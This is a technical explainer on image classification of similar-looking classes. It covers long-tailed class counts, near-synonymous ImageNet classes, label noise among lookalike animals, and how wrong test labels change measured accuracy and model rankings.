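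If new photographs arrive in the same proportions, the common beetle is the better guess. A model that *always* named it would be right for 2,000 out of 2,020 photographs, an accuracy of 99%. But it would miss every rare beetle in a survey meant to find them.

Correcting for the counts is easy. Resampling trains the network on the rare class's photographs more often, and reweighting multiplies the loss on them. Logit adjustment, which subtracts $\ln n_k$ from each class's score, can work even after training. In the beetle example, it cancels the last term and leaves odds of 20 to 1 for the rare species. But it will also misidentify some common beetles with a similar spot as the rare species, and where the lookalike really is a hundred times as common, these errors can outnumber the correct identifications of the rare species.

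*Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025) compiles results on iNaturalist 2018, a collection of 8,142 species, that show this trade-off between accuracy on common and rare species. cRT, a method that retrains only the final layer on class-balanced data, scored 69.0% on the most common species and 63.2% on the rarest. LWS, which only rescales each class's weights, scored 65.0% and 65.5%. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 65.2% and 65.9%. More elaborate methods reached over 73% without doing worse on the rarest species, so a long tail of rare classes doesn't always lead to failure.

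*A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) argues that when retraining the last layer is enough to fix poor accuracy on rare classes, the features must already have contained the information needed to recognize them. Rebalancing can't add information that the features lack. *BAPE* (2025) reports that, on a long-tailed version of ImageNet, accuracy with logit adjustment was 68.0% for classes with more than 100 training images and 34.2% for those with fewer than 20.

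A stronger pretrained network can help, though perhaps least where the classes are most alike. *SciLT* (2026) found that fine-tuning large pretrained networks helped substantially on long-tailed collections of everyday objects and scenes, but only marginally on iNaturalist 2018.

Liu and Burghardt (2026), in *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, tested several remedies on 3.7 million North American camera-trap images in 48 classes. More than half of the images show domestic cows. They capped every class at 100,000 images and compared the ordinary loss with three designed for long tails. The best combination reached 99.40% on the test set, compared with 99.34% for the ordinary loss with the same training schedule, which shrinks the training steps when progress stalls. The two tied at 99.22% on the less common classes. On three other camera-trap collections, the ordinary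 loss with that schedule scored 48%, 32% and 62%. The best long-tail loss generally did somewhat better there, but scores for some rare classes collapsed with every loss. *Long-tailed Species Recognition in the NACTI Wildlife Dataset* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that two of these classes, horse (63 images) and wild turkey (148 images), fell to about 0% on photographs from elsewhere. Repeating so few images during training mostly teaches a network to recognize those particular images.

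### Variety as well as number

A hundred photographs of one bird are worth far less than photographs of a hundred birds. A formula that statisticians use for surveys gives a sense of how much less. If $n$ photographs come in groups of $k$ per individual, and two photographs of the same individual have correlation $r$ in some feature, then for estimating that feature's average they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

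independent photographs. Take $r$ to be 0.5. A hundred photographs of ten birds, ten of each, are worth about 18, and a hundred of a single bird are worth two. A network does more than estimate averages, so these are not predictions of accuracy. But the problem is the same: with only one bird to learn from, the network can't tell a mark of the species from that bird's torn feather.

Camera traps produce this kind of repetition automatically. The Australian cameras in Shahinfar and colleagues' study took ten pictures each time an animal triggered them. The researchers spaced their samples over the whole recording period, and they advise training on images that are as distinct as possible rather than on bursts. It therefore matters whether "500 images per class" means 500 animal visits or 50.

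Gaps in a collection lead to errors that a specialist could often predict. Male mallards have green heads, while the females are brown and look much like the females of several other ducks. Suppose a collection shows mostly male mallards but includes plenty of brown female gadwalls. A network trained on it will tend to label female mallards as gadwalls. Another thousand photographs of male mallards won't help, but photographs of females would lower the error rate at which the learning curve levels off.

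Insects can differ even more within a species. Pucci and colleagues' beetle photographs include larvae, pupae and eggs as well as adults. When they tested their networks on photographs from a Swedish wildlife portal, the best network's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 69.3% on beetles, but only from 93.6% to 90.6% on dragonflies. The dragonfly collection averaged about 2,100 training images per species, and the beetle collection about 220. However, the mix of species also changed, and beetle accuracy could have fallen just because the average no longer depended on the same common species.

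### Collecting more of what the model confuses

Collecting more examples and more varied ones costs money, so it makes sense to spend it on the classes that the confusion matrix shows a model confuses. *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (Nishikawa, 2026) describes an effort to recognise six species of birds of prey near Japanese wind turbines in time to stop the blades. An early classifier often mistook white-tailed eagles for the closely related Steller's sea eagles, a mistake that made up 61% of its errors on white-tailed eagles.

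Nishikawa increased the number of Steller's sea eagle images from 463 to 2,050, including 1,000 frames from 33 videos, and white-tailed eagle images from 1,069 to 3,069. He kept new material only if the species named by whoever filmed it matched his own identification using a guide. After retraining, recall for white-tailed eagles rose by up to 38.6 percentage points on images the old model had not trained on, and the share of errors in which the model answered "Steller's sea eagle" fell to 15%.

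In its early mistakes, the classifier favoured the eagle with fewer training images, which is the opposite of what unequal image counts alone would be expected to cause. Some other cause must have outweighed the difference in counts, perhaps a lack of variety in the photographs of white-tailed eagles.

The size of the gain is also hard to interpret. Nishikawa added images of all six species and retrained the large network from which the smaller ones learned, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the extra eagle images. Going by the size of each collection, about four fifths of the test images also came from the new round of collecting. All 2,000 new photographs of white-tailed eagles came from iNaturalist, so the new model had trained on pictures much like those in the test, while the old one had trained on fewer or none. A cleaner experiment would train two models with the same number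 of added images, one with images of only the confused pair and the other with images spread across all the species, and test both on photographs from a source that neither had used.

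## Classes that name nearly the same thing

Collecting more photographs can't separate two labels that mean the same thing. ImageNet, for example, has one class for laptops and another for notebook computers. In a confusion matrix, near-duplicate classes like these can look just like two similar eagles, but collecting more photographs of the eagles makes sense because they belong to different species.

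Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers normally use as its test set. One photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that looks almost identical to the American sidewinder to a non-expert. A reverse image search traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the team changed the label to "sidewinder". The photograph was hard to classify, but it had a correct label. A search couldn't establish whether a computer is a laptop or a notebook, because people now use the two words for the same machine.

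### How ImageNet's classes overlap

In their 2024 analysis of ImageNet's flaws, Kisel and colleagues looked for overlapping classes. They took the classes on which a strong network, EfficientNet-L2, made many errors, clustered them by computer, and reviewed the clusters by hand. They found 151 problem classes in 48 groups and identified four kinds of relation between classes in the same group.

| Relation | Examples | Problem with a single label |
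|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | Laptop and notebook computer; sunglass and sunglasses | Both labels fit the same object |
| One class inside another | Indian elephant and tusker; bathtub and tub | The broader label also fits the narrower object |
| Part and whole | Space bar and computer keyboard; car wheel and sports car | A picture of the whole usually includes the part |
| Usually photographed together | Sea anemone and anemone fish; microphone and stage | The picture contains two different objects |

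Only the near-synonyms and some of the nested classes are near-duplicates. A microphone and a stage are easy to tell apart, but a photograph that shows both is allowed only one label.

Some of the nearly synonymous class names originally meant different things. WordNet, the source of ImageNet's class names, defines a "sunglass" as a convex lens that focuses sunlight to start a fire. The image searches presumably returned ordinary sunglasses, and the workers who checked the images accepted them. As a result, ImageNet has two classes of ordinary sunglasses.

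To see how much the 151 problem classes matter, Kisel and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a vision-language model that compares a photograph with the names of all 1,000 classes. Its accuracy on the validation images was 73.47% for the problem classes and 86.59% for the rest. The problem classes make up 15% of the images but account for about 26% of the errors. If OpenCLIP did as well on them as on the others, its overall accuracy would rise from 84.61% to 86.59%.

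Part of this gap comes from choosing classes that another network had already done badly on. The figures also combine all four kinds of overlap with labelling mistakes, so they don't measure the effect of near-synonyms alone.

### Cats and laptops

Two of the groups combine these causes. WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat, and a tabby as a cat with a grey or tawny coat "mottled with black". By most dictionary definitions, every tiger cat is a tabby. "Tiger cat" is also a common name for several small wild cats of Central and South America. Some of these appear in the tiger cat class, as do real tigers, which have their own class.

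Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the training images of all three classes:

| ImageNet label | Answer: tiger cat | Answer: tabby | Answer: tiger | Answer: other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger cat | 6.9% | 57.2% | 23.8% | 12.1% |
| Tabby | 8.5% | 76.4% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Tiger | 0% | 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.7% |

OpenCLIP labelled only 6.9% of the "tiger cat" images "tiger cat". It labelled more than half of them "tabby", which is usually a fair description of a striped house cat, and 23.8% "tiger". Because OpenCLIP recognised nearly all the images in the tiger class and called none of the tabbies tigers, Kisel and colleagues take 23.8% as an estimate of how many "tiger cat" images really show tigers. Counting "tabby" as correct would raise accuracy on this class from 6.9% to 64.1%, but the images of tigers would still be mislabelled as "tiger cat" in the dataset.

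The classes in the laptop group are closer to being two names for one thing. OpenCLIP classified 35.8% of the laptop images as laptops and 44.6% as notebooks. It classified 17.2% of the notebook images as laptops and 65.8% as notebooks. Among the images it placed in either class, its choice matched the label about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The extra 12 points may reflect an older usage, in which laptops were larger and more powerful and notebooks were slimmer.

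The wording of the class name had a larger effect than that. When Kisel and colleagues used ImageNet's own name, "notebook, notebook computer", OpenCLIP recognised 16% of the notebook images. With "notebook computer" alone, it recognised 66% of the same images.

### The ceiling on a near-duplicate pair

A photograph of a portable computer could enter ImageNet through a search for "laptop" or "notebook". The worker who checked it was shown only the label from that search and would probably have approved either one. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* points out that in such cases an image's label depends on which search returned it, and the worker's judgement has little effect.

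Suppose that this process assigns label A to a share $p$ of the images and label B to the remaining $1-p$, at random. Nothing in an image then helps to predict its label. If a classifier answers A on a share $q$ of the images, its expected pair accuracy is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) .$$

This expression is a straight line in $q$, so its highest value is at one of the ends. Always answering A gives $p$, and always answering B gives $1-p$. No classifier can beat

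$$\max(p,\,1-p) .$$

With a 70:30 split, the best strategy is to always give the more common label, which is right 70% of the time. Giving the two answers in the same 70:30 proportion as the labels is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so the accuracy ceiling for a pair labelled truly at random is 50%. Neither a larger network nor more photographs labelled in the same way can raise it. In the learning-curve formula, the floor $c$ for such a pair is an error of 50%.

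### How a model can beat the ceiling

Real labels are seldom perfectly random. Imagine that shops tend to post computers on plain white backgrounds and call them notebooks, while owners photograph them on desks and call them laptops. If 80% of the white-background pictures have the label "notebook" and 80% of the desk pictures have the label "laptop", a classifier that looks only at the background will be right 80% of the time. In general, let $p(x)$ be the share of images that look like $x$ and have label A. The ceiling becomes the average, over all the images, of

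$$\max\big(p(x),\,1-p(x)\big) .$$

The extra 30 points in this example come from the model learning how people post and collect pictures. Moving the same computer from a desk to a white sheet would change the model's answer from "laptop" to "notebook". Accuracy could fall back to 50% on pictures from people with other habits, or lower if the habits were reversed. A high score on this pair would therefore not mean that the model could recognise two kinds of computer.

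Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, found evidence of such learning in real networks. They relabelled the validation images, allowing more than one label per image. They then calculated the score of an imaginary "unbiased oracle" that picks at random from each image's valid labels. If the original labels favoured none of the valid choices, no network could do better.

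The oracle scores only 29.9% on desktop computers because 87% of those images also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. Noisy Student, one of the best networks at the time, scored 71.1%. On cucumbers, which often share a picture or a label with zucchini, the oracle scores 74.2%, Noisy Student scored 93.2%, and VGG-16, a much older network, scored 70.5%. Beyer and colleagues also ranked the scores for 253 ambiguous classes, leaving out animals that their raters often got wrong, and found that the best recent networks scored above the oracle throughout the ranking. They concluded that a significant part of the progress on ImageNet had come from exploiting biases in its labels.

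Networks don't seem to beat the oracle only by naming the most prominent object, which would work if the original labels usually named it too. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* reports that in 650 of 2,156 images with several objects, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. Networks still matched the ImageNet label on these images far more often than a random choice among the objects would.

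One example is the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet that often appears with a more prominent military uniform. Searches for the helmet return pictures of men in uniform, but searches for uniforms seldom return the helmet, so choosing "pickelhaube" whenever one is visible is a good way to predict the label. A network that does this may well recognise both objects, but it has also learned which one somebody was searching for.

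### The same problem in other collections

New images don't solve the problem if they are labeled with the old list of classes. Volkov and colleagues examined six test sets that use ImageNet's classes, including one made up of sketches. For images on which two very different models gave the same answer, they counted how often that answer disagreed with the label. After correcting the ImageNet labels, they found such disagreements 1.7 to 5.8 times as often in the other test sets as in ImageNet. This is a rough guide to label quality, because two models can agree on a wrong answer, especially for sketches. The count also includes mistakes of every kind, so it doesn't show how many come from overlapping classes.

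Biologists can change the list of classes after the photographs are taken. North American ornithologists split the western flycatcher into two species in 1989, the Pacific-slope and the Cordilleran flycatcher, and merged them again in 2023. The two look nearly the same, and birdwatchers separated them largely by location and call. A photo collection from the years in between could have two labels for what is now one species. A network might learn to predict those labels from the scenery, since one form lives near the Pacific coast and the other further inland.

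When a species is split, older photographs keep the broad name while newer ones get the narrower names, which leaves one class inside another. Domestic ferrets pose a similar problem regardless of when a photograph was labelled. They descend from the European polecat and can interbreed with it, and the dictionary entry that Kisel and colleagues quote gives the ferret two scientific names, one as a separate species and one as a form of the polecat.

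Identical-looking cars also limit accuracy, but for a different reason. Suppose a manufacturer sells an unchanged car in 2014 and 2015, and a dataset has a class for each model year. If 60% of the photographs show 2014 cars and nothing visible shows the year, no classifier can exceed 60% accuracy on the pair. Unlike the laptop and the notebook, each car has a correct label, which its owner could look up in the registration papers, but the label can't be determined from the photograph.

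### Merging classes or accepting either label

The simplest remedy for near-synonyms is to merge them. Laptop and notebook would become one class with 2,600 training images, and the network would no longer have to learn an arbitrary distinction. But scores on the shorter list would not be directly comparable with more than a decade of published scores on the full 1,000 classes.

Accepting either label is less disruptive, because the images and the list of classes stay as they are. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, do this with a list $E$ of equivalent pairs. If $L_i$ is the set of valid labels for image $i$, they extend it to

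$$L_i^* = L_i \cup \{\,b : \{a,b\}\in E \text{ for some } a\in L_i\,\}$$

and count an answer as correct if it is in $L_i^*$. Anyone who has kept a network's old predictions can rescore them this way without retraining it.

The list has 12 pairs of classes that name nearly the same thing. If a network guessed at random within each pair, accepting either label would raise its overall accuracy by 1.2 points (600 of 50,000 images). That is nearly as large as the 1.5-point gap between the best two networks on the original labels in Volkov and colleagues' comparison. New and old scores are therefore comparable only if both were computed with the same list.

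Experts also disagree about what belongs on such a list. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) uses one-way rules for nested classes. Under these rules, "tub" is a correct label for a bathtub, but "bathtub" is not correct for every tub. The paper also uses a one-way rule for Siberian huskies and Eskimo dogs. The 2026 list counts both pairs as fully equivalent. For the dogs, this is because most images in the Eskimo dog class show huskies. One-way rules preserve more detail, but they assume that the images in the broader class fit its name.

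The 2026 list also includes bookstores and libraries, which are different places even if their shelves look alike. Kisel and colleagues note that a cash register can distinguish them, but under their rule a model that uses this clue gets no credit for it. Vasudevan and colleagues go further and treat weasels, minks, polecats and black-footed ferrets as one class. Merging works well for synonyms, but these are different animals. Merging them avoids penalising models for some very unreliable labels, though a model that can tell a mink from a ferret then scores no better than one that can't.

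### Allowing several labels or rewriting the definitions

Some classes, such as keyboard and space bar, mean different things but appear in the same image. For these, listing every class present and accepting any of them works better than treating the two as equivalent. Beyer and colleagues showed raters up to eight candidate labels at a time and ended up with 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. They dropped the other 3,163 images because no label survived. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* found that networks scored more than 10 points lower on images with several objects than on those with one. Almost all of that gap disappeared when the label of any object in the image counted as correct.

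Counting either label as correct makes the test more lenient, because a model that always outputs "monitor" may never have to recognise a desktop computer. The score also depends heavily on who drew up the labels. Volkov and colleagues scored EVA-02, a leading network trained on ImageNet, against three earlier sets of new labels, each covering a different selection of validation images. Its accuracy was 84.7%, 91.4% and 96.3%. On the original labels it scored between 90.7% and 90.8% on all three selections, so the choice of images explains little of the spread.

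A stricter alternative is to crop the image to a region that contains only one annotated object and ask the model to label it. Volkov and colleagues made 38,628 such crops. EVA-02 scored 77.8% on them, compared with 91.4% on whole images with several labels allowed. Each crop has a single correct label, but cropping removes some of the surroundings, and some crops show objects that were not the subject of the photograph.

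Rewriting the definitions deals with the cause of the overlap, and takes the most work. Volkov and colleagues had their annotators study the images in a group of related classes before labelling any of them, and write down what each class actually contained. The class "ear, spike, capitulum", which should contain ears of grain in general, turned out to be almost entirely maize. The annotators then followed a different rule for each kind of overlap:

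- For near-synonyms, they picked one of the labels and used it consistently.
- For nested classes, they chose the narrowest label that fitted, and a program added the broader one.
- For parts and wholes, they labelled both.

These rules keep more detail than merging does, but changing a class's definition also changes what its score measures. Kisel and colleagues renamed the class "black-footed ferret" to "domestic ferret" because nearly all its images show pets. Old and new scores for that class therefore refer to different animals.

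A definition can also fit one part of a dataset and not another. All the validation images in the class "canoe" show kayaks, and OpenCLIP's accuracy on them rose from 48% to 100% when Kisel and colleagues changed the name to "kayak". But the class's training images mostly show canoes. A network trained on them under the new name would learn to call a canoe a kayak, so the dataset's builders would also have to re-sort the training images.

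## Wrong labels in collected data

Re-sorting ImageNet's canoes and kayaks would fix one class, but many photographs are mislabelled even in classes with clear definitions. Minks and polecats are different animals, for example, so a polecat labelled "mink" is a mistake. Researchers call such mistakes label noise. They tend to occur between classes that look alike, where a classifier most needs correct labels, rather than at random.

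### Why errors gather between lookalikes

ImageNet's builders did not give workers similar classes to choose from, so a worker looking at a heron could reject the label "crane" only if they knew how the two birds differ. *Fine-Grained Classification with Noisy Labels* (Wei, Feng and colleagues, 2023) says that ambiguity between classes leads to more wrong labels in fine-grained collections generally.

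For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 experts to check the 13,450 validation images in ImageNet's 269 classes of wild animals. The experts judged 12.3% of the labels wrong, with error rates ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. In the crane class, 22% of the images showed herons or egrets.

Mistakes could enter at two points. The image search relied on text from whoever had posted the photograph, who might have misidentified the animal, and a worker with no special training then approved the result. A search for a rare animal also tends to return its more common lookalike. Other errors came from ambiguous names. The goldfinch class should contain the European species, but 90% of its images are wrong, and most of those show the American goldfinch. In the class for the kit fox, which is a distinct species, 92% of the images show the young of other foxes,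 because "kit" also means a fox cub.

Asking more workers to check a label helps only if the typical worker is right. Suppose each worker independently has a 30% chance of approving a wrong image. A majority of five will then approve it 16% of the time. If most people mistake the animal for its lookalike, so that the chance is 60%, the majority will approve it 68% of the time, and a larger panel will do even worse.

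Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, quizzed paid workers and birdwatchers on sparrows and shorebirds. The combined answers of ten paid workers were wrong more than 30% of the time when there were 37 possible answers. A single experienced birdwatcher was more accurate than the ten workers together.

Showing workers the likely alternatives helps. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition*, Krause, Sapp and colleagues (2015) asked workers to confirm dog breeds. They showed workers examples of the breed beside examples of the two breeds that a classifier most often confused with it, and corrected workers who got a hidden test question wrong. On a set of difficult images, the error rate was 23.8%, compared with 28.5% with an ordinary screen, and workers took less than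 half as long.

### The weasel family

ImageNet's labels can be very unreliable, as they are for weasels, minks, polecats and black-footed ferrets. For their 2024 analysis, Kisel and colleagues asked an expert to relabel the images in these four classes. The table gives the results for the validation set, which has 50 images per class.

| ImageNet label | Correct | What many of the other images showed |
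|---|---|---|
| Weasel | 44% | Polecats (16%), domestic ferrets (10%), minks, otters and badgers (6% each) |
| Mink | 68% | Animals too unclear to identify (30%) |
| Polecat | 32% | Domestic ferrets (40%) |
| Black-footed ferret | 2% | Domestic ferrets (80%) |

Only 73 of the 200 labels were correct, and the causes of the errors differ by class. The black-footed ferret is an endangered, nocturnal animal that few people have photographed. Luccioni and Rolnick, whose experts also rejected 98% of the images in this class, note that most of them show pet ferrets inside houses. The search probably returned photos of pets, and the workers approved them.

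Polecats are harder to separate from ferrets. Polecats tend to be more muscular, with darker fur and a sharper white face mask, but even experts can struggle to tell the two apart. Part of the problem in the weasel class is that definitions overlap. American English often uses "weasel" for the whole family, and if minks, polecats and ferrets counted as weasels, 76% of the labels in that class would be right.

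The mink class has hardly any clearly wrong labels, but it contains photographs in which the animal is too blurred, distant or well hidden for the expert to identify. A better-trained worker could have kept the pet ferrets out of the black-footed ferret class, but could not have identified the animals in these photographs.

### What wrong labels do to training

A network can learn the right answer from partly wrong labels. Take a large group of training photographs that show the same kind of animal in much the same way, and let $s_k$ be the share of them with label $k$. If the network gives each photograph in the group the probabilities $p_k$, its average loss is

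$$-\sum_k s_k \ln p_k .$$

This is lowest when $p_k = s_k$ for every class, so training pushes the network's probabilities towards the shares of the labels. Its first choice is then the most common label. If 80% of the wolves are labelled "wolf" and 20% "husky", a well-trained network will classify every wolf as a wolf, and so be right more often than its labels. If only 40% are labelled "wolf" and 60% "husky", it will classify every wolf as a husky, and more photographs with the same mixture of labels will only bring its probability for "husky" closer to 60%.

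*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) proves that, if labelling errors depend only on the class, a network that minimises the usual loss gives the right answer exactly when the true label is more frequent than any single wrong one. As *LiLAW* (2025) points out, more than half of a class's labels can therefore be wrong if the mistakes are spread over many classes. For errors spread evenly over $K$ classes, *Label Noise* (2024) gives the limit on the share of wrong labels as $(K-1)/K$, which is 99.5% for 200 classes but only 50% for two. Mistakes between lookalikes go mostly to one or two other classes, so the 50% limit is more realistic for them.

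The ferret labels are beyond the limit. The expert found 65 domestic ferrets among the 200 validation images, with 40 labelled "black-footed ferret", 20 "polecat" and 5 "weasel". If the training images have the same mixture, and nothing else in a picture predicts its label, a network will learn to give any domestic ferret probabilities of 62%, 31% and 8% for those three labels, so it will call every one a black-footed ferret. It will also have almost no pictures of real black-footed ferrets to learn from.

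Even a network whose first choice is wrong may have learned to separate the classes. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires only that the error rates of the two classes' labels add up to less than 1. Suppose 60% of wolves are labeled "husky" and 10% of huskies are labeled "wolf". The trained network gives "wolf" a probability of 40% for wolves and 10% for huskies. Its first choice is "husky" both times, but a user who knew the error rates could set the cutoff at 25% and tell the two apart. If the rates were 60% and 40%, both animals would get a probability of 40%, and the labels would contain no information for telling them apart.

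All this assumes that the network treats similar photographs alike. A large network trained for long enough can instead memorise each image's label. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) tracked a network as it trained on deliberately corrupted labels. Among the mislabelled images whose true class was one of the network's options, the share it classified correctly rose at first, then fell almost to zero as it memorised the wrong labels.

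### How much noise networks have tolerated

In early work on birds, Van Horn and colleagues, with help from ornithologists, found 494 wrong labels in CUB-200-2011, about 4.4% of the dataset. About half of these images showed species outside its 200 classes. To see whether errors on this scale matter, the researchers randomly swapped some of the training labels in NABirds among 555 categories. With 5% or even 15% of the labels wrong, test error rose by much less than 5 or 15 percentage points. This was reassuring, but random swaps among that many categories are a mild kind of noise by the argument above.

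A second experiment used real mistakes. The experts checked every image that the photo-sharing site Flickr had returned for 40 of the CUB species, and the researchers trained classifiers on different selections:

| Training images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All search results, unchecked | 6,475 | 78% |
| Images that experts approved | 5,257 | 78% |
| Images that all five paid workers approved | 1,277 | 68% |

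About 19% of the unchecked images had wrong labels, but they were as useful as the experts' selection. Requiring a unanimous vote reduced accuracy by 10 points, mostly because it discarded many good photographs.

Krause and colleagues searched the web for each bird species' scientific name and trained a network on the resulting images without anyone checking them. The network scored 87.7% on CUB-200-2011, compared with 84.4% for the same type of network trained on the benchmark's own images. Removing images that appeared in the results for more than one species raised the score to 89.0%. It reached 92.3% when they first trained the network on web images of 10,982 bird species and averaged its answers over many crops of each test image.

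The web images gave better results because there were more of them. A search could return about 800 per species, while CUB-200-2011 has about 30 per species for training. Krause and colleagues estimated that two web images were as useful as one benchmark image. But on dog breeds, training on the unchecked web images gave 78.5% accuracy, slightly less than the 80.6% from the benchmark's own training set.

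Krause and colleagues distinguished pictures of something other than a bird, such as a range map, from pictures of the wrong bird. They expected the maps to matter less, because no test image shows a map. Pictures of the wrong bird can make it harder for the network to learn the difference between two species. In their test on 10,982 species, 74% of the remaining errors were between species of the same genus.

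Later work has tried to limit the harm by finding the wrong labels during training. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* does this in three stages:

1. The program compares the network's answer for each image with the label. If they are close, and images with similar features also fit that label, it treats the label as correct.
2. For the remaining images, it compares the network's answers for two altered versions of the picture. If the answers agree, it assumes that the picture belongs to another class on the list, and replaces the label with the network's own best guesses.
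3. If the answers disagree, it assumes that the picture shows something off the list. It then uses the image only to teach the network one class that the picture does *not* show.

The paper tested the method on web images of birds, cars and aircraft with at least 25% of the training labels wrong. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images averaged 61.9% with ordinary training and 87.1% with the new method. On Animal-10N, a collection of five pairs of easily confused animals with about 8% wrong labels, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 86.2%. Some of the gain may not come from handling wrong labels, since the method also adds training signals that can improve features in general. The new method scored 82.8% on birds, lower than Krause and colleagues had reached a decade earlier with ordinary training and far more web images, though they used a different network.

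It is less clear from these experiments whether mistakes concentrated in similar classes are harder to handle than mistakes scattered at random. On CIFAR-100, an older noise-resistant method called JoCoR scored 43.5% with half the labels scattered at random, but only 32.7% with 40% of them moved to similar classes. Ordinary training scored higher when the labels were moved to similar classes, and the newest method scored about 60% in both cases.

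### What wrong labels do to a test score

More data can average out wrong labels in training, but a wrong test label makes a correct answer count as an error, however good the model is. When Van Horn and colleagues corrupted the test labels as well as the training labels, even 5% wrong labels clearly changed the measured accuracy.

Take two similar classes, a model with true accuracy $a$, and a test set in which a random share $\rho$ of the labels name the other class. The model's answer matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

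$$a(1-\rho) + (1-a)\rho .$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, a model that is right 98% of the time scores only 78.8%, and a perfect one scores 80%. Wrong labels also shrink the measured differences between models. A second model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 74.0%, so a real gap of 8 points becomes 4.8.

The formula assumes that the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the labellers'. If the training labels come from the same kind of worker as the test labels, the model may learn to make the same mistakes. Let $m$ be the share of test images on which both the model and the label are wrong. Measured accuracy is then

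$$a - \rho + 2m .$$

The measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy when $m$ is more than half of $\rho$, meaning that the model repeats more than half of the labellers' mistakes. With $\rho = 0.2$, a model that repeated all of their mistakes and made no others would be right 80% of the time but score 100%, while the much better model scores 78.8%.

Krause and colleagues noticed that some "hooded oriole" test images in CUB-200-2011 actually show the black-hooded oriole, a different species that isn't in the dataset. A network trained on web images gave answers that didn't match these labels. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning on the benchmark's own training images can teach a network such irregularities and so raise its score.

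Switching to the expert's labels changed which of two models scored higher on images of the weasel family. Kisel and colleagues compared the models on the 159 images in which the expert had identified a weasel, mink, polecat or domestic ferret. One was EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's labels, and the other was GPT-4o, a multimodal language model that OpenAI released in 2024. EVA-02 scored higher on the original labels, 73.6% to 64.2%, but GPT-4o scored higher on the expert's labels, 84.3% to 80.5%.

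Scoring against the original labels had understated both models' overall accuracy, GPT-4o's by much more, but had overstated EVA-02's accuracy on ferrets. EVA-02 matched 74% of the original labels in the class with the pet ferrets, but recognised only 60% of the ferrets that the expert identified.

GPT-4o's lead depends on the large share of ferrets, which make up 65 of the 159 images. GPT-4o recognised all 65, and EVA-02 recognised 39. But GPT-4o recognised only 5 of the 28 polecats, compared with 23 for EVA-02. If each of the four animals counted equally, EVA-02 would still be ahead, by 86% to 78%. The corrected labels show that the original comparison was unfair to GPT-4o, but not that GPT-4o is better at telling these animals apart.

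### Checking the labels again

One way to find wrong test labels is to look at the images that good models apparently get wrong. In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues did this for a network with 3 billion parameters. They used 20,000 validation images for which earlier reviewers had listed the acceptable labels, and about a fifth of the images had more than one. The network made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five people examined them all and found that 298 (44%) were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the original label. The network's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%.

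Of the 378 mistakes that remained, 78% were between similar things. In one, the network classified a chinchilla, which has no class of its own, as a hamster. The panel rated about 40% of the 378 as "major", meaning obvious to a person who knows the classes, so label noise did not explain all the mistakes. Most confused pairs of classes came up only once or twice, so cleaning the labels for a few pairs would have removed few of the errors.

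Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that this method misses a wrong label when every model predicts it, because nobody reviews the image. A review of apparent mistakes can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, and the wrong labels it misses make models look more accurate than they are.

Kisel and colleagues avoided this in 2026 by relabelling all 31,250 validation images in 625 ImageNet classes, whether or not any model disagreed. They left out most wild animals as too difficult for non-experts, but kept the dog breeds. Trained annotators marked every ImageNet object in each picture, or recorded that there was none. To help them remember the 1,000 classes, the screen listed the top 20 predictions from existing models, which could have nudged them towards the models' answers.

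The new labels did not include the original label for about 9.5% of the images, and another 4.3% contained nothing from any ImageNet class. The table shows how the new labels changed the scores of six models. The last column covers the 1,894 images with a single new label that differs from the original.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change (points) | Where a single new label contradicts the old |
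|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 (multimodal language model) | 37.1% | 47.9% | +10.8 | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-VL (multimodal language model) | 68.7% | 76.7% | +7.9 | 37.9% |
| GPT-4o (multimodal language model) | 76.4% | 82.4% | +6.0 | 38.3% |
| SigLIP 2 (trained on images and text) | 84.1% | 87.1% | +3.0 | 33.9% |
| EfficientNet-L2 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 88.2% | 88.9% | +0.7 | 27.2% |
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 90.1% | 90.0% | −0.1 | 26.8% |

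The models that depended least on ImageNet's labels gained the most. GPT-4o was 13.7 points behind EVA-02 on the original labels and 7.7 points behind on the new ones. It was ahead in the last column, as one would expect if EVA-02 had learned some of the original labellers' habits.

The changes come partly from new scoring rules, as well as from correcting wrong labels. The new test accepts any of several labels when a picture contains several objects, and it counts every answer as correct for the 4.3% of images with no valid label. Leaving those images out makes little difference to the comparison. GPT-4o is then 8.0 points behind EVA-02.

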